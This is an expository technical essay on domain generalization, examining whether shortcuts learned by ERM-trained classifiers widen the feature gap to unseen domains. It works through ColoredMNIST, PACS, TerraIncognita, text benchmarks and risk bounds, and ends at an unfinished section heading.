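# Do shortcuts learned on source domains widen the feature gap to unseen domains and hurt transfer?

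## Training on some domains and testing on another

Domain generalization is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it predicts well on data from a source not used in training. This matters in practice because accuracy on new data from the training sources does not reliably predict accuracy on data from other sources. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of networks that were trained to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 in chest X-rays from some hospitals and did much worse on X-rays from others.

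The usual explanation for poor transfer is that a network learns cues that predict the label in its training data but not elsewhere. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, argue that such cues also push apart the network's internal representations of known and unseen data, and that a penalty that keeps these representations close makes gains on the known data carry over to the unseen data. This account combines several claims, and separating them requires precise terms.

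### Domains, risks and cues

A *domain* is a data source, such as a hospital, a camera location, or a drawing style, with its own joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. A model is trained on labeled data from *source domains* and tested on an *unseen domain*, whose data is not used in training. Two domains can differ in how their inputs look, in how common each label is, or in which label a given input tends to have.

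The models in question are neural networks with two parts. The *feature extractor* $f_\theta$ computes a vector of numbers from each input, its *features*, and the *classifier* $g_\phi$, usually a single linear layer, turns that vector into a label. The symbols $\theta$ and $\phi$ stand for the adjustable weights of the two parts. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction, higher being worse, and the *risk* on a domain $D$ is the expected loss there:

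$$R_D = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(g_\phi(f_\theta(x)),\,y)\big].$$

On the source domains this quantity is the *source risk*, on the unseen domain the *target risk*. Nobody can compute a risk exactly from a finite sample, so the standard recipe is to average the loss over the training examples and pick the weights that make the average smallest. This is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. With $K$ source domains, $n_k$ examples from domain $k$ and $n$ examples in all, ERM solves

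$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k}\ell\big(g_\phi(f_\theta(x_j^{k})),\,y_j^{k}\big).$$

The objective contains only the loss, and every example has equal weight regardless of domain. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses a slight variant that averages the loss within each domain first, so that a small domain counts as much as a large one.

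*Domain adaptation* is easier than domain generalization because some data from the target domain, usually without labels, are available during training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses this difference to distinguish the two problems. With unlabeled target images, one can compute how far their features lie from the source features and train the network to shrink that distance. In domain generalization, a method cannot measure this distance until training is over. It can only compare the source domains with one another and assume that whatever they share will also hold in the unseen domain.

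*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained on photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. The network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a similar failure in a commercial image-tagging service. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for cows by the sea, "cow" was not among its five most confident labels.

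Grass in this example is a *shortcut*, a cue whose relation to the label holds in the source domains but changes in others. The animal's shape is an *invariant cue*, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain considered. Zhang and colleagues, who call these non-core and core factors, give two more examples of shortcuts from the literature. One is snow behind wolves, in a dataset where no husky stood in snow. The other is rulers beside skin lesions, because rulers appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions. Other researchers call shortcuts "spurious features".

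A feature counts as a shortcut because its relation to the label changes between domains, so a shortcut can be complex or part of the object itself. The training data may show little sign of this change. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another. The difference between those figures hints that grass is a shortcut, and pooling the data removes that hint. If the figure were 90% in both countries, grass would look as stable as the cow's shape.

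### Three data sets

Much of the evidence comes from three collections of images, which differ in how much anyone knows about the shortcuts in them.

Li and colleagues built PACS because earlier benchmarks contained only photographs, and the differences between those were small for modern networks. PACS is named for its four domains, which are photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Its 9,991 images show seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) and come from existing research collections and Google Images. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) counts 1,670 photos, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, so holding out the sketches removes almost two fifths of the data from training. Li and colleagues compared a network trained within a domain with one trained on the other three. The network trained on the other three was 20.2 points less accurate on average,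 twice the loss on VLCS, an earlier benchmark made of four photo collections.

TerraIncognita consists of pictures from camera traps, which are cameras left in the wild and triggered by heat or motion. Beery and colleagues assembled 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, in 15 classes of animal plus empty frames. Each location is a domain. Because the camera never moves, the background barely changes, and because each location has its own mix of species, a network can often predict the animal from the background. *WildIng* (2026), which still uses the dataset, also lists poor light at night, motion blur, animals half hidden by vegetation, and animals too close to the lens as difficulties.

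In the original experiment, a network misclassified 19.06% of test images from locations it had trained on and 41.04% of those from new locations. Beery and colleagues then cropped each image to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background. Both errors fell by more than half, to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than twice the error at known ones. So if the background is a shortcut here, it cannot explain the whole gap. A shift in the overall mix of classes probably doesn't explain it either, since the pooled known locations and the pooled new locations had similar mixes. Most later benchmark results are for a smaller version of the dataset, with 24,788 images, 10 classes and four locations, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz prepared for DomainBed, their software for comparing methods under equal conditions.

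Arjovsky and colleagues built the shortcut into ColoredMNIST, an artificial dataset, so they know what it is. They start from MNIST, a standard collection of grayscale handwritten digits, and treat each image as follows.

1. Give it a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the network has to predict.
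3. Copy the final label into a color code, and flip the code with a probability that depends on the domain: 0.2 in the first, 0.1 in the second, 0.9 in the third.
4. Paint the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The first two domains are for training and the third is for testing. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the recipe, puts 30,000 images in each training domain and 10,000 in the test domain. The two flips fix how far each cue can be trusted:

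| Domain | Role | Color matches label | Digit matches label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | source | 80% | 75% |
| Second | source | 90% | 75% |
| Third | unseen | 10% | 75% |

Without the label noise in step 2, the digit would predict the label perfectly and a network would not need the color. The noise lowers the digit's accuracy to 75% on the pooled source data, while color alone predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, so ERM favors color. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network with ERM that reached 87.4% accuracy on the source domains and 17.1% on the third, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of network, trained on the images without their color, scored 73.0% on the third domain.

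Conclusions from ColoredMNIST may not carry over to PACS and TerraIncognita. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in ColoredMNIST the domain changes the relation between image and label, whereas in the other two sets it changes what the images look like and probably doesn't affect the true label of a given image. Those two sets may well contain shortcuts, but nobody has listed them.

### Two ways for features to differ

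The distance between two domains' features has two meanings, and a claim can be true of one and false of the other.

*Marginal mismatch* is the distance between the two feature distributions, ignoring the labels. Suppose two shops buy fruit from the same supplier, but one sells mostly apples and the other mostly bananas. A heap of fruit from one shop looks unlike a heap from the other, although an apple from one is just like an apple from the other. *Class-conditional mismatch* is the distance between the feature distributions for inputs of the same class. It would arise if one shop sold its bananas green and the other ripe.

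Li and colleagues used a marginal distance to show how far apart the PACS domains are. They averaged ready-made deep features over all the images in each domain, regardless of class, and compared the averages. This comparison can miss a shortcut. In ColoredMNIST, about half of the images in every domain are red, so features that encoded only color would show no marginal mismatch. Within the class labeled 1, however, 80% or 90% of the source images are red, compared with only 10% of the test images.

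The literature's terminology adds to the confusion. Yeom and colleagues use "marginal distributions" to mean the label frequencies, $P(Y)$, and call a difference in these a prior mismatch. They use "feature mismatch" to mean a difference in the class-conditional feature distributions.

### Holding one domain out

Researchers estimate how a method will do on a domain they have no data from by holding out one of the domains they do have. In a *leave-one-domain-out* test, they train the model on the other domains and measure its accuracy on the held-out one, then repeat this for each domain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the standard example from PACS, training on photos, paintings and cartoons and testing on sketches. The four PACS domains require four runs, which yield four accuracies and an average. Li and colleagues set aside a tenth of the source images for tuning and tested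 on the whole held-out domain.

Averaging results over the held-out domains can hide the case where a shortcut hurts transfer. DomainBed holds out each of the three ColoredMNIST domains in turn, and the third domain reverses the link between color and label. When the first or second domain is held out, the third is among the sources, so color matches the label in only about half of the pooled training images and the digit is the better cue. Color is the better cue in training but misleading at test time only when the third domain is held out.

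The same phrase also refers to two procedures used during training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe choosing a method's settings by holding out each source domain in turn, and Yeom and colleagues build the idea into the learning itself, treating one source domain at a time as unseen. Neither procedure uses the real test domain.

### The claim and its four links

Yeom and colleagues derive an upper limit on the target risk with three terms: the source risk, a term for differences in label frequencies, and a term for the class-conditional mismatch of features. They measure that mismatch by the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. ERM directly minimizes only the source risk. They argue that this is not enough, because minimizing the source risk often leads a model to learn shortcuts, and this "paradoxically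 increases the feature shift term". They therefore add an *alignment penalty* to the training loss, which grows with the mismatch between the source domains' features. It draws the features of each image toward the average features of the same class in the other source domains. They say the penalty ensures that gains on the source domains "genuinely transfer to unseen targets".

The sentence about shortcuts is a comment on the theory, not a proven theorem. It also doesn't specify what the mismatch is larger than. The mismatch could be larger than it was before training, or larger than in a network that reaches a similar source risk without the shortcut. These two claims require different measurements.

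Taken apart, the argument has four links:

1. Training that minimizes source risk alone takes up shortcuts.
2. Shortcuts widen the class-conditional mismatch between source and unseen domains.
3. The wider mismatch raises the target risk.
4. Aligning the features of the source domains repairs this.

Shortcut learning, a wider feature gap and worse transfer can each occur without the others. A network may learn to recognize cows by the grass around them and then be tested on photographs from a new farm that is just as green, so the shortcut neither widens the feature gap nor increases error. Features may also shift a long way in a direction to which the classifier gives no weight, which widens the gap without changing the predictions. Target error can rise without a shortcut, as when a network has learned to tell animals apart by their coats and then has to classify line drawings that don't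 show them.

The fourth link requires the further assumption that reducing the distances between source domains also reduces their distance to an unseen domain. The penalty may also improve accuracy on sketches for a reason unrelated to the first three links, such as regularizing the network during training. Better accuracy alone therefore does not confirm that shortcuts had widened the gap or that the penalty closed it.

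## Why minimizing source error favors shortcuts

The claim that ERM learns shortcuts is easiest to check in an example small enough to count by hand. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely et al., 2021) gives one with two source domains and one unseen domain. Each input is a list of four bits, and the label is 0 or 1. The model is linear, so it multiplies each bit by a weight, sums the results and adds an offset. Every domain contains three kinds of input.

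- Half of the inputs have all four bits at 0, and their label is 0.
- Another 40% have label 1. Their first bit is 1 in every domain, and so is one other bit: the second in the first source domain, the third in the second source domain, and the fourth in the unseen domain.
- The last 10% have only the first bit at 1. Of these, 30% have label 1 and 70% have label 0.

The first bit is the invariant cue. A model that answers 1 whenever this bit is on makes mistakes only on the last group's 0 labels, 7% of the data, so it scores 93% in every domain. A model that uses the second bit instead does better in the first source domain, where it misses only the last group's 1 labels, 3% of the data, and scores 97%. The third bit works equally well in the second source domain. Both bits are always 0 in the unseen domain, so a model that depends on them always answers 0 there and is right 57% of the time.

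Shi and colleagues trained the model with ERM, which gave the first bit a weight of 2.8, the second and third bits 3.3 each, and the fourth bit 0, with an offset of −2.7. The model learned the invariant cue, the first bit, but the offset almost cancels its weight, so the first bit alone does not determine the prediction. Accuracy was 97% on the source domains, 4 points higher than the invariant solution, and 57% on the unseen domain, 36 points lower.

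Pooling the source domains again hides the shortcut, even though the second bit is 97% accurate in one domain and at most 57% accurate in the other. Shi and colleagues' method rewards weight updates that reduce the loss in both domains at once. It reached 93% accuracy everywhere, but its source accuracy was lower than ERM's.

### When the shortcut is the better predictor

The model with the lowest source error in this example uses the shortcuts, so its reliance on them isn't a training failure, and more data from the same domains or a better optimizer wouldn't remove it. The same is true of ColoredMNIST, where color predicts the pooled source labels better than the digit does.

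A shortcut can help ERM reach a lower loss even when it is less accurate than the invariant cue. If the invariant cue is sometimes wrong, a shortcut that errs on different examples adds information. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested a version of ColoredMNIST in which the digit matches the label 90% of the time and the color matches it only 80% and 75% of the time in the two source domains. ERM scored about 73% on the unseen domain, far above its 17% on the original version but about 13 points below their oracle reference.

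The most recent evidence comes from text. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, took three collections (book reviews to sort into helpful and unhelpful, news articles to sort by four topics, and film plots to sort into thrillers and romances) and gave each a shortcut in three ways:

- *Label-generated*: they inserted a marker word that depends on the label.
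- *Confounding*: a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word.
- *Selection bias*: they inserted nothing, and kept mostly texts in which some existing property agrees with the label.

For the label-generated and selection shortcuts, the cue agreed with the label in 70% of one source domain and 90% of the other. For confounding, the experiments varied how closely the word tracked the hidden variable. Each shortcut was completely reversed in the test domain. The table gives ERM's accuracy in percent, first on held-out source data and then on the reversed domain.

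| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 81.4 → 11.7 | 81.0 → 41.7 | 81.2 → 14.7 |
| Confounding | 86.9 → 50.1 | 86.2 → 24.4 | 74.0 → 62.2 |
| Selection bias | 84.3 → 54.4 | 92.6 → 75.6 | 79.4 → 20.9 |

Random guessing would score 50% on the reviews and films and 25% on the news. Grunenwald and colleagues compared ERM with Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimization (IRM), which adds a penalty when the best classifier differs between source domains. IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM on source data and 6.9 to 58.1 points higher on the reversed domain. So in all nine cases, a solution that depended less on the shortcut existed but had lower source accuracy.

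Two further results suggest that ERM's reliance on a shortcut depends on how well other features predict the label. When Grunenwald and colleagues added more label noise, which weakens the real signal but not the shortcut, ERM's accuracy on the reversed domain fell further. They also trained classifiers to tell pairs of professions apart, using a dataset of 397,000 biographies in which gender predicts profession. Gender matched the profession's typical gender in 99% and 80% of the biographies in the two source domains, and in none of those in the test domain. ERM's test accuracy averaged 28.3% for the five pairs of professions with the most similar meanings, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58.4% for the five most dissimilar pairs, such as rapper and nurse, where the text gives clearer evidence of the profession and gender adds less.

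All of these text classifiers use the same frozen feature extractor, the pretrained language model DistilBERT, and Grunenwald and colleagues trained only the linear classifier on top of it. The distance between the source and unseen domains' features was therefore the same under ERM as under IRM. The linear classifier alone can rely heavily on a shortcut and lose much of its accuracy as a result. This supports the first link of Yeom and colleagues' argument but not the second.

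### Which cue a network learns first

The explanation so far applies only when the invariant cue leaves some error for the shortcut to remove. But networks still use the background to classify animals, even though an animal's shape is usually enough to identify it. A second explanation is that networks trained by gradient descent, which reduces the loss step by step, learn some cues sooner than others. A cue that is easy to extract can then dominate even if it is less accurate.

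Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, work this out for a small convolutional network with two layers. Each input consists of patches. One patch contains the invariant cue with strength $\beta_c$, and this cue always agrees with the label. Another contains the shortcut with strength $\beta_s$, which agrees with the label in a share $\hat\alpha$ of the training examples. The rest is noise. If $x_t$ measures how far one of the network's filters has aligned with a cue after $t$ steps, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the alignment grows as

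$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta A x_t^2 .$$

The coefficient $A$ depends on the cue. For the invariant cue it is at most of the order of $\beta_c^3$, and for the shortcut it is at least of the order of $\beta_s^3(2\hat\alpha-1)$. The factor $2\hat\alpha-1$ appears because examples in which the shortcut disagrees with the label pull the filter the other way. Growth depends on the square of the current alignment, so a small lead compounds quickly. The shortcut wins the race if

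$$\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3(2\hat\alpha-1).$$

Taken at face value, this means a shortcut that agrees with 95% of the labels has to be only about 4% stronger than the invariant cue, while one that agrees with 60% has to be about 70% stronger. Deng and colleagues prove that when the shortcut is much stronger than the invariant cue, the network learns the shortcut early in training and barely learns the invariant cue during that phase. If the invariant cue is stronger, the network learns it first, however unbalanced the data.

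Their experiments on artificial data are consistent with this. When the shortcut was the stronger cue and matched 98% of the labels, ERM was right on 97.7% of all test examples but on none of those where the shortcut misled. When the invariant cue was stronger and the shortcut still matched 98% of the labels, ERM learned the invariant cue. The result was less extreme on Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures set against land or water, where 95% of the training backgrounds match the type of bird. ERM scored 97.1% on average and 70.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. A network that used only backgrounds would have scored close to zero on that combination, so this one must have learned a good deal about birds.

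Chen and colleagues reach a milder conclusion about the order of learning. Their inputs also contain two cues, both imperfect. The invariant cue is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, and the shortcut is wrong with a probability that varies by domain and is lower on average. For a two-layer network with a linear activation function, they prove that ERM learns both cues from the start and that the shortcut gains more at every step. The linear activation probably explains part of the difference from Deng and colleagues' result, since it removes the squared term that amplifies an early lead. Chen and colleagues use their theorem to explain why ERM can fail on new domains even though retraining only its classifier often restores much of the accuracy.

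The two theorems differ on how much of the invariant cue survives, and the Waterbirds result is closer to what Chen and colleagues describe. In both theorems, whether the shortcut dominates or takes priority depends on how strong and reliable it is compared with the invariant cue.

Yeom and colleagues cite both papers for the weaker claim that shortcuts can influence the risk and mismatch terms. They cite nothing for their sentence about a paradoxical increase. Neither paper's main text measures a distance between the features of two domains. Deng and colleagues track the alignment of the filters with each cue, along with accuracy on subgroups of a single distribution, so their setting has no separate domains. Chen and colleagues use several domains, but they also track alignment, and they judge learned features by the accuracy of classifiers fitted to them. Both papers are evidence that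 ERM learns shortcuts, but the effect of those shortcuts on feature distance remains to be derived or measured.

### Why the second cue may not catch up

The shortcut's early lead matters because the network often doesn't go on to learn the invariant cue just as well. One proposed reason is *gradient starvation*. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it describes how frequent cues slow the learning of rarer ones.

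Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, an example affects the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong answer. With two classes, that probability is typically near 0.5 before training. Once a shortcut has made the network 95% confident in the right answer, the probability is 0.05, and the example has a tenth of its original effect. The network then learns little from the invariant cue, even though the example still contains it.

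Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) show the effect in *Gradient Starvation* with points in a plane. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes that a straight line could not quite separate, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, although its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, several standard remedies against overfitting, and a different optimizer all failed to bring back the curved boundary.

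Pezeshki and colleagues also prove that when the learning of two cues is coupled, strengthening the dominant cue reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. Because overconfident outputs cause this problem, the researchers propose replacing the usual penalty on large weights with one on large outputs.

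Gradient starvation can occur whether or not the dominant cue is a shortcut. If that cue also holds in the unseen domain, starving the weaker ones can even help by preventing overfitting, as Pezeshki and colleagues point out. The theory explains why a network may rely on one cue, but whether that cue fails in the unseen domain depends on the data.

### Margins and network size

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, set out to find the least that has to go wrong for ERM to use a shortcut. They consider tasks that ought to be easy:

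- The invariant cue always determines the label, and its distribution is the same in every domain.
- The shortcut takes only two values in training, such as a green or a yellow background, and within each class it is independent of the invariant cue.
- The two cues reach the model as separate inputs, so it has nothing to disentangle.

They study linear classifiers. When a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent drives these classifiers toward the *maximum-margin* solution, which is the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples.

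Maximizing the margin protects against shortcuts in a simplified case where cows and camels are reduced to four points, with shape either +1 or −1 and background either green or yellow. The widest-margin boundary then depends on shape alone, even if cows on sand are very rare, because the margin does not depend on how many examples are at each point. Real cows do not all fall at one point, which changes the result.

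The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. When examples vary in many dimensions, separating many of them by shape takes larger weights than separating a few. A modest weight on the background supplies part of the score for the typical examples, the cows on grass and the camels on sand. Shape then has to contribute a large score only for the few exceptions, which keeps the total weight small. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *geometric skew*. They tested it on the same two classes of digits as ColoredMNIST, using a representation that let a linear classifier separate the classes without error from the digits alone, plus one added input that stood for a background color. As they strengthened the link between color and label in training, the maximum-margin classifier's accuracy on data with the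 link reversed fell steadily.

A second mechanism, the *statistical skew*, arises because training stops after a finite time, and it affects even the four-point example. Typical examples outnumber exceptions, so the weight on the background grows at first. Once the classifier relies mainly on shape, the loss is small on nearly every example, so the unneeded background weight shrinks very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that in their easy tasks, a linear classifier does not rely on the shortcut when neither skew is present. They have no such proof for deeper networks, but their experiments with these networks on modified digit and object images show both effects.

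Larger networks may favor shortcuts more strongly. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) study overparameterized models, which have more adjustable weights than they need to fit every training example. In their model of the data, a shortcut agrees with the label in a majority group and disagrees in a minority group, and both the shortcut and the invariant cue are noisy. A large model can use the shortcut for the majority and memorize the minority examples by their individual noise. It then reaches zero training error without learning a general rule for the minority. If it learned the invariant cue instead, it would have to memorize more examples, because that cue is noisy too. As in the geometric skew argument, the model can easily fit a few exceptions one by one, but this argument depends on a noisy invariant cue,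 which Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately exclude.

These explanations can all be true at once, but they have different remedies. If the shortcut is the better predictor on the source data, only a different objective or different data can remove it from the solution. If the invariant cue would have been enough but training failed to reach it, changing the optimizer, the regularization or the balance of examples may work. Deng and colleagues, for instance, first trained on a small set with equal numbers of each bird and background combination, then gradually added the remaining data. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.0% to 90.3% without a penalty on feature distances.

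### Whether more varied sources rescue ERM

If shortcuts depend this much on the data, a better choice of source domains might make ERM safe. Zheng and Teng (2026) support this idea in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, arguing that ERM approaches a model that predicts equally well in every domain once the source domains differ enough from one another. They see this as one reason ERM often matches methods designed for unseen domains.

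Zheng and Teng's first result is that the best linear model under ERM is already invariant if the causal relation between inputs and label is linear and neither the domain nor any hidden variable disturbs it. This condition rules out confounders, and they concede that few real situations satisfy it. The result also applies to a single source domain, so it does not depend on variety among source domains.

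The main theorem does concern variety. Suppose that there are $E$ source domains, each with a rule that gives the correct label without noise. Suppose also that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most $\alpha$ for any two of them. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of domains in which the learned model misses the correct rule by some small amount $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

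$$(1-\sigma)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2E}},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\alpha+\log 2}{\log(E-1)} .$$

This limit falls as $\alpha$ rises, which Zheng and Teng take to mean that larger differences between domains help. The inference is doubtful because $\alpha$ is only an upper bound on those differences. Nearly identical domains satisfy a large bound as well as a small one, so the theorem would give them the same small error limit. The theorem also applies to any model, regardless of training method, so its result is not specific to ERM. It requires $E \ge 2e^{\alpha}+1$, which means at least four source domains, while a leave-one-domain-out test on PACS has three.

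On the standard ColoredMNIST, Zheng and Teng's ERM network had 28.3% accuracy on the unseen domain. When they raised the share of images in which color disagrees with the label from 20% to 50% in one source domain, accuracy rose to 49.5%. Swapping the colors of the test images changed accuracy by 56.5 points in the first case and 27.2 in the second, so the network depended on color much less in the second. Across a series of such runs, accuracy on the unseen domain rose from 28% to 56% as the difference between the two source domains grew, still well below the 64.5% they report for a network trained on grayscale images.

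However, raising that share not only makes the source domains more different but also lowers color's match with the label in the pooled data to 70%, below the digit's 75%. This drop alone could account for the improvement.

In ColoredMNIST, suppose color disagrees with the label in 5% of the images in one source domain and 25% in another of equal size. Pooling these domains gives the same distribution as pooling two domains that each have 15% disagreement. ERM trains only on the pooled data, so apart from chance it would learn the same model in both cases. Variety among the sources therefore helps ERM here only to the extent that it weakens the shortcut on average.

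A method that compares source domains can use differences in how often a shortcut agrees with the label. In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues held the average agreement at 85% and widened the gap in agreement between the two source domains. IRM's accuracy on the reversed domain tended to rise with the gap. With no gap, IRM behaves like ERM because its penalty has no difference to detect.

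## What a shortcut does to the terms of the risk bound

Grunenwald and colleagues' text classifiers show that a shortcut can ruin transfer without changing any distance between features. The second step in Yeom and colleagues' argument is that shortcuts increase one of these distances, which appears as a term in a *risk bound*, an inequality that puts an upper limit on the target risk. Whether shortcuts do increase it depends on which distance the bound contains and what that distance is compared with. A small example that can be worked out by hand settles most of this.

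### A bound that needs no target labels

Much of the theory builds on an inequality that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for two classes, one source domain and one target domain. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from, and let $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the two domains. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

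$$\epsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda .$$

The middle term, $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, is a distance between the two domains' input distributions. Any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and the distance is twice the largest difference between those shares over all pairs of classifiers. Estimating it requires no labels. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does well on both domains, and Ben-David and colleagues say that we then cannot hope to find a good target classifier by training on the source.

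The distance here measures the mismatch between the marginal distributions of the inputs. A change in how inputs relate to labels doesn't affect this distance and must appear in $\lambda$, which nobody can estimate without target labels.

An earlier paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, applied the bound to features, and one of its experiments shows how misleading the measurable terms can be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a program to tag words with their parts of speech, using 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and tested it on biomedical abstracts. To measure the distance between the two kinds of text, they trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier errs on a share $e$ of the examples, the distance is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. They compared three sets of features: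 the original 3 million, 200 random combinations of these, and 200 combinations chosen by structural correspondence learning, a method that relates the other features to ones common in both domains.

| Features | Training loss | Distance between domains | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

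Random combinations brought the domains much closer together than the original features did, but the target error more than doubled. The paper's text describes the error of the random combinations as much lower, but its table shows the opposite. The training loss also rose, but by far less than the distance fell, so the sum of the two measured terms dropped from about 1.80 to 0.48. Random combinations discard information about the words, so $\lambda$ probably rose too, but the experiment did not measure it.

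### A bound that goes class by class

Yeom and colleagues do without $\lambda$ by comparing domains one class at a time. In their Theorem 3.2, $\pi_S(c)$ and $\pi_T(c)$ are the shares of class $c$ in the pooled source data and in the target domain, $P_{S,c}$ and $P_{T,c}$ are the distributions of that class's features, and $R_{S,c}$ is the source risk on that class alone. The theorem states that

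$$R_T\ \le\ R_S+\sum_c|\pi_T(c)-\pi_S(c)|\,R_{S,c}+L\sum_c\pi_T(c)\,W_1(P_{T,c},P_{S,c}).$$

In the paper, the target is one of the source domains, held out for a round of training. The proof doesn't depend on this, so the inequality also holds for a domain never seen in training.

$R_S$ is the source risk, which ERM minimizes. The first sum accounts for a change in label frequencies. Suppose 90% of the source data belongs to one class, on which the average loss is 0.1, and 10% to another, on which it is 1.0. The source risk is 0.19. In a target domain with equal numbers of each class and otherwise identical features, the risk is 0.55. The sum is $0.4\times0.1+0.4\times1.0=0.44$, so the theorem's bound is 0.63, a little above the true risk of 0.55. Yeom and colleagues say that minimizing the overall source risk also keeps this sum small, because it lowers the risk on each class. This is only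 loosely true for rare classes, because a class with 1% of the source data contributes only 1% of its risk to the total.

The question concerns the second sum. $W_1$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance, and $L$ is a *Lipschitz constant*, the most the loss can change per unit of distance in feature space. If moving a class's source features an average distance of $W_1$ turns them into its target features, the average loss on that class can change by at most $L\,W_1$.

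To prove the bound, Yeom and colleagues insert an imaginary domain between source and target, with the target's label frequencies and the source's features. Moving from the source to this domain changes only the label frequencies, and moving on to the target changes only the features. Each sum in the bound limits the effect of one of these moves. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded and has a finite Lipschitz constant. The error rate has no such constant, because an arbitrarily small change that crosses the decision boundary turns a right answer into a wrong one. Strictly, the theorem therefore bounds the risk under a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy on a bounded feature space.

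Their Theorem 3.4 compares an unseen domain $T$ with mixtures of the $K$ source domains. For any weights $\alpha_k\ge0$ that add up to 1,

$$R_T\ \le\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k R_k+L\,W_1\Big(T,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k D_k\Big).$$

The target risk is at most a weighted average of the source risks, plus $L$ times the distance between the target and a mixture of the sources with the same weights. We can choose the weights that minimize this bound. The bound has no separate term for label frequencies, so the distance has to account for labels, but the theorem does not specify how.

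Both distances involve the target domain, so neither can be computed during training. A further theorem therefore connects the first distance to the alignment penalty.

### The step that is missing

Both inequalities hold for every model, however it was trained. Neither involves ERM or makes the distance depend on the source risk. Yeom and colleagues add that link in a comment. They write that the terms "are coupled" because the same features determine both, and that a model that lowers its source risk through shortcuts thereby increases the distance. They cite nothing in the comment, and earlier in the main text they cite prior work only for the weaker claim that shortcuts can influence the two terms. They repeat the comment in an appendix and cite three works there for the part about learning shortcuts. Two of these, by Chen and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues, track other quantities,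 and the third is a 2022 paper by Izmailov and colleagues on feature learning in the presence of spurious correlations. Yeom and colleagues assert the increase in distance without deriving it.

According to the appendix, the same growth of the distance makes ERM insufficient even when the unseen domain is a mixture of the source domains. But in that case Theorem 3.4 allows weights $\alpha_k$ that reproduce the unseen domain exactly. The distance is then zero for every network, whatever shortcuts it uses, and the target risk is the weighted average of the source risks. ERM can still do poorly there because of the first term of the bound. It may have accepted a high risk on one source to get a low risk on another, and the unseen domain may resemble the high-risk source.

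### Two cues and one linear model

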